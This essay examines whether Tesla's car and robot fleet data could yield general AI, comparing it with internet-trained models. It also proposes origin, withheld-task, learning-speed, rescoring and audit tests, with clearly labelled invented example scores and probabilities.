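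Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, when it had several hundred vehicles and Tesla had already built more than a million cars. Waymo made up for having less data with extra sensors, detailed maps and staff who could advise a car remotely when its software couldn't handle a situation. Having the most data was therefore not decisive even for driving, where the case for a large fleet is strongest. Fleet data may still have helped, since Waymo's cars are a fleet too.

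Tesla's supporters can answer that it took on a harder problem by relying on cameras and trying to make its software work anywhere. This approach may eventually let it add cities faster than Waymo and with less preparation. Tesla is growing quickly. In November it passed Waymo in driverless vehicles registered in Texas, with 1,507 to Waymo's 1,321, though Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car may not be carrying passengers.

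Two days after that count, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, began giving public rides in Dallas. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) treats this as evidence that the software can transfer to new places. But Dallas was new only to the Cybercab, because Tesla's Model Y robotaxis had been driving there unsupervised since April.

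### Mathematics and paid work

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, and mathematicians had used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September.

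Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well. A failed attempt at a proof uses only computing time, and a proof checker can verify with certainty whether an attempt succeeded. A car learning on a public road has neither advantage. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* therefore raises the possibility that the intelligence models gain this way doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

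Results on freelance work suggest that the models' abilities are broader than that. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and between 18% and 21% for three other models. Fable 5.2 still fell short on most projects, but skill at mathematics alone could hardly explain such a large improvement.

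### What this means for the fifth premise

The broadest abilities so far have appeared in models that learned without a fleet. If fleets supplied something essential to general intelligence, we would expect the systems with the most fleet data to have the broadest abilities. This doesn't refute the strong form of premise 5, which says AGI requires fleet data. A model that fails at most freelance projects and can't fix a pipe is not yet AGI in the full sense, and the remaining abilities might require physical experience. But the strong form is much less plausible than it was in 2022, when a supporter could reasonably have expected text-trained models to stall well short of their current abilities.

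The comparison is uneven because Tesla trained its networks to drive, while AI companies trained theirs to handle almost any request a customer might type. A fairer test would be to train a model as large as the leading language models on a fleet's recordings alone, for many tasks besides driving.

Proofs and freelance projects are also digital tasks, and the Remote Labor Index excludes physical jobs by design. Physical skill lags far behind. In October 2026 Musk called the fine motor skills a humanoid needs "shockingly difficult" (Teslarati, *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot*). He said nobody had yet shown a robot combining precision with force, for example by driving a small self-tapping screw into wood. Later that month he blamed problems with Optimus's hands, durability and AI for pushing deliveries to late 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to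 late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

This lag supports the weak form of premise 5, in which fleet data adds abilities that other training leaves out. But part of the problem is mechanical, and more training data won't fix that part. Musk also said it was hard to make touch sensors that don't break after a few thousand cycles.

General models have begun to make progress on robotics too. On RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, Anthropic reports a score of 64.9% for Fable 5.2 and no more than 39.4% for the other models it lists. GPT-6 Astra has directed a robot through software tools without any robot training. Simulated tests are weak evidence of how well a model can handle real materials, but data-centre models seem to be expanding into physical work faster than driving systems are expanding into tasks other than driving.

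A supporter might also say that nobody should expect general intelligence from a car, because a car can carry only a small model. Version 15 of FSD has roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier versions, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), but it still has to run on the car's own computer. Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026) quotes Musk as saying on 22 November that cars will keep their present computer, AI4, because it is "enough to solve superhuman driving". The newer AI5 chip will go to Optimus. Musk's claim weakens the supporter's reply, because if a small model can drive better than any person, driving probably doesn't require the broad understanding that premise 3 depends on.

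Humanoid fleets hardly exist yet, so the part of Musk's claim that concerns them is largely untested. The driving record is therefore evidence mainly against the part about cars.

### Learning to drive in thirty hours

A teenager can learn to drive in about 30 hours, which is 900 miles of practice at 30 miles an hour. A rough estimate of Tesla's training data is 900 million miles, so the teenager must be relying on something other than driving data.

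One reply is that the teenager's driving lessons are only fine-tuning, in machine-learning terms, and that the years before them were pretraining. By 17, a person has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours and has learned how objects move, what other people are likely to do and perhaps how to ride a bicycle. This fits Musk's view that physical experience matters. But hardly any of that experience came from driving, so this is a better argument for humanoids, or any other source of varied data, than for cars.

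Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with a company's entire training data. In an online discussion, he proposes instead comparing a human learner with a machine that has spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching YouTube and reading books, followed by 30 hours of driving real cars with little instruction. He argues that no known general-purpose learning algorithm could learn to drive as well as a human from that experience. If one could, he reasons, somebody would already have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He concludes that the brain can do something existing algorithms can't, even with the same data.

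His debate opponent partly disagreed. They gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a reinforcement learning method designed to need little data, could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person. The larger version would need over a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's current car computers have, which could explain why no company has put such a system in a car. They accepted that learning to drive the way people do still requires a few missing ideas, but did not expect those ideas to be very different from existing methods.

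The size of today's robot datasets gives Byrnes some support. Xiaomi's dataset contains about as many hours as a teenager has been awake, and Generalist's contains about five times as many, yet neither company has reported a robot that can learn something as different as driving in 30 hours. The comparison is loose, since a child's experience is more varied and includes years of conversation. The closest result so far is probably GEN-1.5, which can learn a new task from seconds of demonstration, but the tasks all involve handling objects.

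Neither explanation suggests that adding more cars would be enough. If the teenager's advantage is broad experience, cars record too little of it, and if the advantage is a better way of learning, more recordings won't provide that.

### The robotaxi argument

For years, sceptics could respond to predictions of imminent AGI by asking why they still couldn't hail a robotaxi. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Rodney Brooks argued that an AI with human-level abilities should be able to drive, so AGI could not arrive before cars that drive themselves anywhere. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years, so by Brooks's reasoning AGI would take at least that long.

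Brooks was right about the short term. Musk had predicted that by 2020 a million cars would have self-driving hardware reliable enough that no one needed to pay attention. Brooks predicted that not one Tesla would be working as a truly autonomous taxi at the end of that year, and none was. Musk kept missing his own deadlines. According to Electrek, every year from 2019 to 2025 he promised full self-driving by the end of the year.

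Brooks said an autonomous taxi had to operate without a safety driver, take paying members of the public where they wanted to go, and use ordinary streets alongside human drivers. Waymo and Tesla now run services like this within limited areas. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026 in California alone. The argument that robotaxis don't exist is out of date, but Brooks's own version still partly holds because no car can yet drive everywhere a person can.

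But the argument was never a good guide to progress in other fields. In 2025, AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, while Tesla's customers still had to supervise their cars. If AGI only has to do cognitive work, as in some definitions, it could arrive before a car that can drive anywhere.

Brooks also called driving "a very low bound" on AGI. A system that can't learn to drive lacks something that people have, but learning to drive wouldn't show that it could do anything else. This is a problem for Musk's argument, which depends on driving leading to much broader abilities.

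Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, draws a different lesson from the delays. He expects similar ones wherever mistakes have serious consequences, including in much software engineering, and this has made him more cautious about when AGI will arrive. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled a perfect demonstration ride in a Waymo car in about 2014, many years before that kind of demonstration became a product. He describes the work in between as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes as much effort as reaching 90% did, and each further nine takes the same effort again. Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

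If errors fell as a power law of dataset size with an exponent of 0.3, gaining each additional nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) from data alone would require a dataset about 2,000 times larger. Companies must therefore have relied heavily on better methods and engineering as well. By Karpathy's account, this effort has mostly improved reliability at one task.

Karpathy also suspected that the companies had moved the human driver out of sight instead of removing the need for one. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) gives some evidence for this, reporting that some Tesla rides that had appeared unsupervised had remote human drivers. But driverless services have grown a lot since he called them minimal. His comparison also doesn't fit every field. A mathematical proof, for example, only has to be right once, and a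 computer can check it before anyone relies on it.

### General models in robot bodies

Many developers now combine the two approaches by putting a general model trained on internet data into a robot and improving it with the robot's experience. Musk's companies seem to be moving the same way. In January 2026, xAI told investors it aimed to build self-sufficient AI that would eventually power humanoids like Optimus, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. Electrek's *Elon Musk’s xAI tells investors it will build AI for Tesla Optimus* (2026) argued that the plan undermined Tesla's image as an AI company. When Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI later that month, its executives said Tesla would otherwise have had to spend similar resources on AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk expected the investment to help Tesla manage its fleets of cars and robots. By March, according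 to Electrek, he was describing a joint project in which Grok would direct Tesla's hardware.

These reports don't establish how much of Optimus's AI will come from xAI, since Tesla is also training the robot. The question matters to Tesla's shareholders, some of whom sued Musk in 2024, accusing him of diverting the company's AI staff and chips to xAI.

Groktimus, the system Musk presented in December, is an early example of what the companies can build together. It played the video game Diablo 4 in real time from the images on the screen, with no robot body, though 함 notes that some foreign media thought the technology needed to be verified. Playing a fantasy game is very different from driving, so if Tesla's driving technology contributed to this ability, it would be the kind of transfer Musk's claim needs. But the system also includes Grok, so we can't tell from the demonstration whether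 the driving technology contributed.

The mixed path doesn't require the strong form of premise 5, because the general ability comes from internet data and the fleet adds physical skill and reliability. It still requires premises 1 and 2, since the robots must record something the internet lacks and the shared model must improve as a result. Premises 3 and 4 are unnecessary because general intelligence no longer has to emerge from the fleet's data. This is closer to Musk's more modest prediction at AI Day that Tesla would probably contribute to AGI.

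## Tests that would tell emergence from specialised competence

Even if a future Optimus could fold laundry, plan a holiday and learn chess in an evening, people would still disagree about whether these abilities came from the fleet's data.

There are three main hypotheses. Under specialised competence, the robot only seems versatile because it has trained on many tasks. Under inherited generality, its breadth comes from internet data. Under emergence, the fleet's recordings give the model abilities well outside driving and handling objects.

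Five tests could help to tell them apart. This table gives the result to expect from each test under each hypothesis.

| Test | Specialised competence | Inherited generality | Emergence from fleet data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin: train matched models with and without each kind of data | Fleet data adds nothing outside the fleet's domain and may do harm | Internet data accounts for nearly all ability outside the domain | Fleet data adds ability outside the domain, even without internet data |
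| Withheld domain: leave out a whole kind of task, then test it | The model does little better than one with no fleet data | Only models with internet pretraining do well | The model does well even without internet pretraining |
| Learning speed: measure the practice needed for new tasks as fleet data grows | Practice time falls only for tasks like the fleet's | Practice time is short for some tasks but barely changes as fleet data grows | Practice time falls even for very different tasks |
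| Continuous score: rescore any sudden jump | The jump turns into a gradual rise in reliability | A real jump follows a change in the internet-trained base model | Ability outside the domain grows with fleet data, suddenly or gradually |
| Audit: rule out hidden help | Much of the apparent breadth disappears | The breadth remains, and the base model has it too | The breadth remains, and the base model lacks it |

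The origin test separates the hypotheses best but requires the most resources. Rescoring and auditing alone can't identify the source of an ability, but they help prevent false positives in the other tests. Different hypotheses may be true of different abilities, so averaging scores across abilities could hide the most interesting result.

### Training four models

For the origin test, a company would train four models of the same size and design, with the same amount of computing: one on internet data, one on fleet data, one on both and one on neither. Each source would get a fixed share of the training, and material that teaches little, such as computer-generated patterns, would fill any gap. If the company instead divided all the computing between the available sources, the model trained on both would get half as much of each as the single-source models and might do worse for that reason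 alone. After this training, all four models would go through the same short final stage to learn the format of the tests.

The tests have to avoid language, because a model trained only on a fleet's recordings can't read an algebra question. One candidate is ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games that Chollet (2026) designed to need no language or outside knowledge. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

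The scores below are invented. They are out of 100, on tests unlike anything in the fleet's recordings. The last column is a mixed case in which fleet data broadens a model only if the model has also learned from the internet.

| Training data | Specialised competence | Inherited generality | Emergence | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Internet only | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
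| Fleet only | 12 | 12 | 35 | 12 |
| Both | 20 | 50 | 70 | 70 |

Each of the first two rows has the same score under all three hypotheses, because the hypotheses disagree only about the effect of fleet data. Without internet data, adding fleet data raises the score by 25 points under emergence and by 2 points under the other two hypotheses. With internet data, adding fleet data raises the score by 20 points under emergence, leaves it unchanged under inherited generality and lowers it by 30 points under specialised competence, because training for the fleet's work has damaged abilities the model already had.

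If the company tested only the model trained on both and got 70, it might announce that general intelligence had emerged from its fleet. Testing the internet-only model would show that 50 of those points could be scored without fleet data, and testing the fleet-only model would show whether the other 20 depended on internet data.

Networks with the same design and training data can score differently by chance, so the company should train each version several times. If scores typically vary by 5 points between runs, the difference between two versions' five-run averages will be uncertain by about 3 points. A 20-point gain would then be convincing, but a 2-point gain could easily be due to chance.

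Three additions would make the results easier to interpret. The company should also test driving or object handling, because if fleet data hadn't improved even those, its failure to help elsewhere would show only that the training had gone badly. It should repeat the experiment with several sizes of model and dataset. If the gain outside the domain stayed near zero while the data grew a hundredfold, a fleet that was too small would be a less likely explanation. Finally, it could train a fifth model on the same number of hours recorded by people with cameras or handheld grippers. If that model did as well as the fleet-trained one, physical data would have broadened the model without the need for a fleet.

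Twenty training runs are practical only on a small scale. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports using about 7,100 hours of graphics-processor time to adapt a 16-billion-parameter model to 1,950 hours of robot demonstrations. Twenty runs like that would take about 142,000 hours, not including the model's earlier pretraining on internet data. Training from scratch on a car fleet's data would take far more.

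### Withholding a kind of task

A cheaper approach is to leave one kind of task out of the model's training data and then test the model on it. For example, a company could remove every recording that involves cloth and replace it with the same amount of other handling data. The company would have to search the images as well as the labels, because a robot also handles cloth in recordings that aren't labelled "folding", such as when it makes a bed or dries a plate.

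It would then compare three models on cloth tasks. N is the score of a model with no fleet data, F the score of a model with all of it, and W the score of the model trained without cloth. The share of the benefit that survives is:

(W − N) / (F − N)

With invented scores of 10 for N, 70 for F and 25 for W, the share is 15/60, or a quarter. The model would have learned something about cloth from handling other things, but most of its skill would have come from practice with cloth. If the model had also trained on internet data, that quarter might come from laundry videos, so the company should also run the test on models without internet pretraining.

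Success in a hidden domain is stronger evidence of emergence when that domain is less like the ones used in training. A robot that has folded towels should fold shirts fairly well under any of the hypotheses. It would be much more surprising if a model trained only on driving learned to sort a toolbox, and more surprising still if it got better at a game with no physical objects.

Robot tests usually hide much less than this. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* describes a simulated job in which a tray of bacon sat on the same fridge shelf in all 199 training demonstrations. In seven of the ten tests, the tray was about 41 centimetres lower. This usefully checks whether a robot has memorised a movement, but the job was still familiar.

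### Measuring how quickly a model learns

Chollet's older definition of intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills, so a test based on it would measure how much practice a model needs instead of how well it finally performs. A company would save copies of its shared model after training on 1%, 10% and 100% of the fleet's data. Outsiders would then choose new tasks that differ from the fleet's work by varying amounts, such as stocking an unfamiliar kind of shelf, wiring a plug and learning a card game. They would record how many hours of practice each copy needed to succeed at each task 80% of the time.

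Nie and colleagues propose a similar experiment for their robot, which saves reusable skills while its neural network stays fixed. They would choose the standard of success in advance, then measure how much of a teacher's time each new task takes as the robot gains experience. If the robot never reached the standard on a task, they would record the maximum time allowed and keep the task in the results. Leaving out failures would make a robot that learned only easy tasks look like a fast learner.

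They expect the teaching time T to fall according to a power law:

T(X) = T∞ + B / X^β

X is the amount of useful experience, T∞ is the teaching time that no amount of experience could eliminate, and B and β are positive constants. If β is 0.3, ten times as much experience halves the teaching time above T∞. The same formula could describe practice time in a fleet test, with X as the amount of fleet data. Researchers would fit it separately to tasks near the fleet's domain and tasks far from it. For the distant tasks, β should be close to zero if the fleet has only specialised competence and clearly positive if general intelligence is emerging.

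This measurement could occupy a robot for weeks if the model learns slowly, so a fixed amount of practice is more manageable. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) gave AI agents 128 practice episodes on each of six simulated household tasks before testing them. Giving successive copies of a fleet's model the same amount of practice would show whether earlier fleet experience had made later learning more efficient. The earlier experiments with AgiBot's robots also measured time to 80% success, but they varied the number of robots, not the model's previous experience.

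### Checking the score and the demonstration

A steady improvement can look sudden if a robot gets credit only for finishing the whole job, as with the 20-step task. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which AI systems control a simulated household robot, is a real example. The winner completed 12.4% of its attempts in 2025, and He and colleagues give 48.2% for the 2026 winner, almost four times as high. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by a Q-score, which gives partial credit for each part of the goal achieved. By that measure, the best result rose from 0.260 to 0.683, a factor of about 2.6. The improvement was large either way, although the second contest had different tasks and shorter time limits.

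A change in the software surrounding a test can also create an apparent jump. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change for an earlier model. Neither model's parameters changed. Researchers who rescore a jump should therefore keep this software fixed, as well as using a continuous score and several training runs.

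Even if a jump in ability outside the fleet's domain passed these checks, the fleet's growth might not have caused it. The company might have switched to a better internet-trained base model at the same time as it doubled its fleet.

An audit deals with the ways a demonstration can mislead, the first of which is selection. The system built by He and colleagues, which came second in the 2026 contest, completed 40.9% of its attempts in their own tests. The figure rose to 79.5% when they took the best result for each test situation from all their past evaluations, which they clearly label as cherry-picking. A company that filmed the same attempts could publish genuine successes in almost four fifths of the situations, even though the system failed most of its attempts. Auditors should fix the number of attempts in advance and publish all of them.

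Task-specific training is harder to spot. He and colleagues divided the 100 tasks into 17 groups and trained a small add-on to the network for each group, which raised success from 21.3% to 26.9%. They also trained add-ons for picking, placing, opening and closing. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that one model completed 27.2% of attempts in the same contest, several models 40.6%, and the complete system 45.4%. These are legitimate ways to build a better robot, and both papers disclose them. But if a company didn't disclose its specialised parts, they could pass for one general model. To prevent this, auditors could keep a copy of the model before choosing the tasks, then check that the company tests that copy.

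Remote operation should be the easiest kind of help to rule out, but disconnecting a robot could also cut it off from its own model in a data centre. Auditors would also have to monitor the data centre to check that every command came from the model.

### How far a result should move a forecast

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that fleet data can produce general ability. A well-run origin test then finds a large gain outside the fleet's domain. If that result had a 60% chance of appearing when the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance when it is false, Bayes' theorem gives:

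(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.030 / 0.125 = 24%

The result is six times as likely under emergence as without it, so it raises the forecast a lot but doesn't make emergence the most likely explanation. The 10% allows for mistakes such as test material leaking into the fleet's recordings. An independent repeat with the same result would raise the forecast from 24% to about 65%. A second test by the same team on the same data would raise it less, because it could repeat the same mistake.

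The next table, also with invented probabilities, compares several results, each starting from the same 5%.

| Result | Chance if emergence is true | Chance if it is false | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain in an audited origin test | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| The same gain without an audit | 60% | 40% | 7% |
| No gain in an audited origin test | 40% | 90% | 2% |
| Impressive demonstration by a robot with internet pretraining | 90% | 80% | 6% |

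Without an audit, the gain is much weaker evidence, because leaks or selection could also explain it. The impressive demonstration hardly changes the forecast, since it would be almost as likely if the generality were inherited as if it had emerged. A failed test lowers the forecast only to 2%, because a supporter could reasonably say that the dataset was too small. To make failure more informative, supporters would have to say beforehand how much data should be enough.

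### What existing benchmarks cover

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 612 comparisons of seven robot models on real robot arms at seven universities. In each, an evaluator chose a task and ran two models on it from nearly the same starting position, without knowing which was which. The evaluator then picked the better one and gave each a progress score from 0 to 100. Because many people invent the tasks, it is difficult for developers to prepare a model for them. However, nobody checks whether a task was absent from a model's training, and the ranking compares models without measuring how capable each one is in absolute terms.

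*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post on the itcanthink blog, points out that RoboArena's tasks are largely picking things up and putting them down. Some teams tried to influence the ranking by volunteering as evaluators and then not finishing their assigned comparisons. RoboArena now marks models that have had few trials.

RoboLab, a simulated benchmark from Nvidia, gives absolute success rates, and Nvidia finds that its rankings agree closely with RoboArena's. As of early December 2026, the leader was AMP1, which uses a language model as an agent and succeeded in 86.0% of trials. Another language-model agent came second with 57.1%. The best vision-language-action model managed 49.2%, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 managed 28.0%. This ranking fits generality inherited from language models better than generality emerging from robot data, although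 the leading systems may also rely on tools that others trained on robot recordings.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge tests longer jobs, which can involve searching several rooms, opening cupboards and cooking. According to Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge*, entrants received 20,000 demonstrations covering all 100 tasks, so the contest measures how well a system performs known tasks in new arrangements. The winning score of 48.2% is therefore evidence of growing competence, but it doesn't show that the system can do unfamiliar kinds of work.

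Language models did surprisingly well there too. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a Q-score of 0.639 on 14 tasks that were hard for π0.5, compared with 0.108 for π0.5, which had trained on the demonstrations. He and colleagues cite another system in which Astra completed 37% of all 100 tasks, in one attempt each, using notes prepared from demonstrations. Preparing for and attempting each task took more than 400 minutes on average, which is too slow for a practical household robot.

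ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to measuring learning speed. People can solve all its games, and Chollet reported that the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2% for Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra when they are tested with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models.

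With OpenAI's own software, the earlier GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, so these models weren't just trying everything. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. It still doesn't consider Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. But OpenAI and Anthropic built models that learn unfamiliar games by interacting with them, and neither company needed a fleet of cars or robots.

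The high scores also make the benchmark less useful for testing Musk's claim, because a model already at 100% cannot score higher if its developer adds fleet data. The origin test would have to use weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 2.82%.

| Benchmark | Origin | Withheld domain | Learning speed | Continuous score | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboArena | No | Partly, because evaluators invent tasks | No | Yes | Partly, because evaluators don't know which model is which |
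| BEHAVIOR 2026 | No | No, because entrants get demonstrations of every task | No | Yes | Partly, because the top entries face private test situations |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No | Partly, because the games are unfamiliar but of a known type | Partly, because it counts actions | Yes | Partly, because ARC Prize runs its own tests |

None of them covers the origin test, and none measures how learning speed changes as a fleet's data grows. But BEHAVIOR's demonstrations are public, so a university could use them for a small trial of the origin test. The demonstrations contain under 2,000 hours of simulated housework, so a negative result would be weak evidence about a fleet of millions, but the trial would show whether the method works.

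### What a company would have to publish

Outsiders can't run the origin test on Tesla's fleet because they have neither the recordings nor the means to train several large models on them. Privacy law would make it hard for Tesla to release the recordings. Comparing finished products can't replace the test because they differ in many ways at once. For example, if FSD version 15 drives better than version 14, the cause could be its larger network rather than the extra driving data.

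Musk's companies are unusually well placed to run the test, since Tesla has the fleet and xAI trains Grok. Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. xAI could train two versions of Grok that differ only in whether they include Tesla's recordings or filler, and compare them. This would cover only half of the origin test, because both versions would have learned from the internet, but it would test whether Tesla's data broadens a language model.

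For others to trust the result, a company would not have to publish its recordings. It would have to publish:

1. The amount of internet, fleet and other data in each model after filtering, with the computing used and the size of the network.
2. The tests and standards of success, fixed before training, with a commitment to report the results whatever they are.
3. Every model's scores inside and outside the fleet's domain, including all the repeated runs.
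4. A description of the tasks in the fleet's data, which independent researchers could check by searching the recordings on the company's premises.
5. Every attempt by the finished robots, including failures, help from people and any training for particular tasks.

Domae and colleagues propose a more detailed version of the last item. They observe that two robots can reach the same success rate after very different amounts of adaptation work. They want developers to record that work and the causes of failure alongside the success rate. These records would help show whether a shared model adapted to a new robot by itself or engineers did most of the adapting.

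A company has little commercial reason to run these tests, because a negative result could hurt its share price, while a vague claim of emergence carries little risk. But a company that did find a large gain outside its fleet's domain would have a strong reason to let outsiders confirm it. Outsiders would therefore have good reason to doubt a company that claimed such a gain but refused to let anyone check it.
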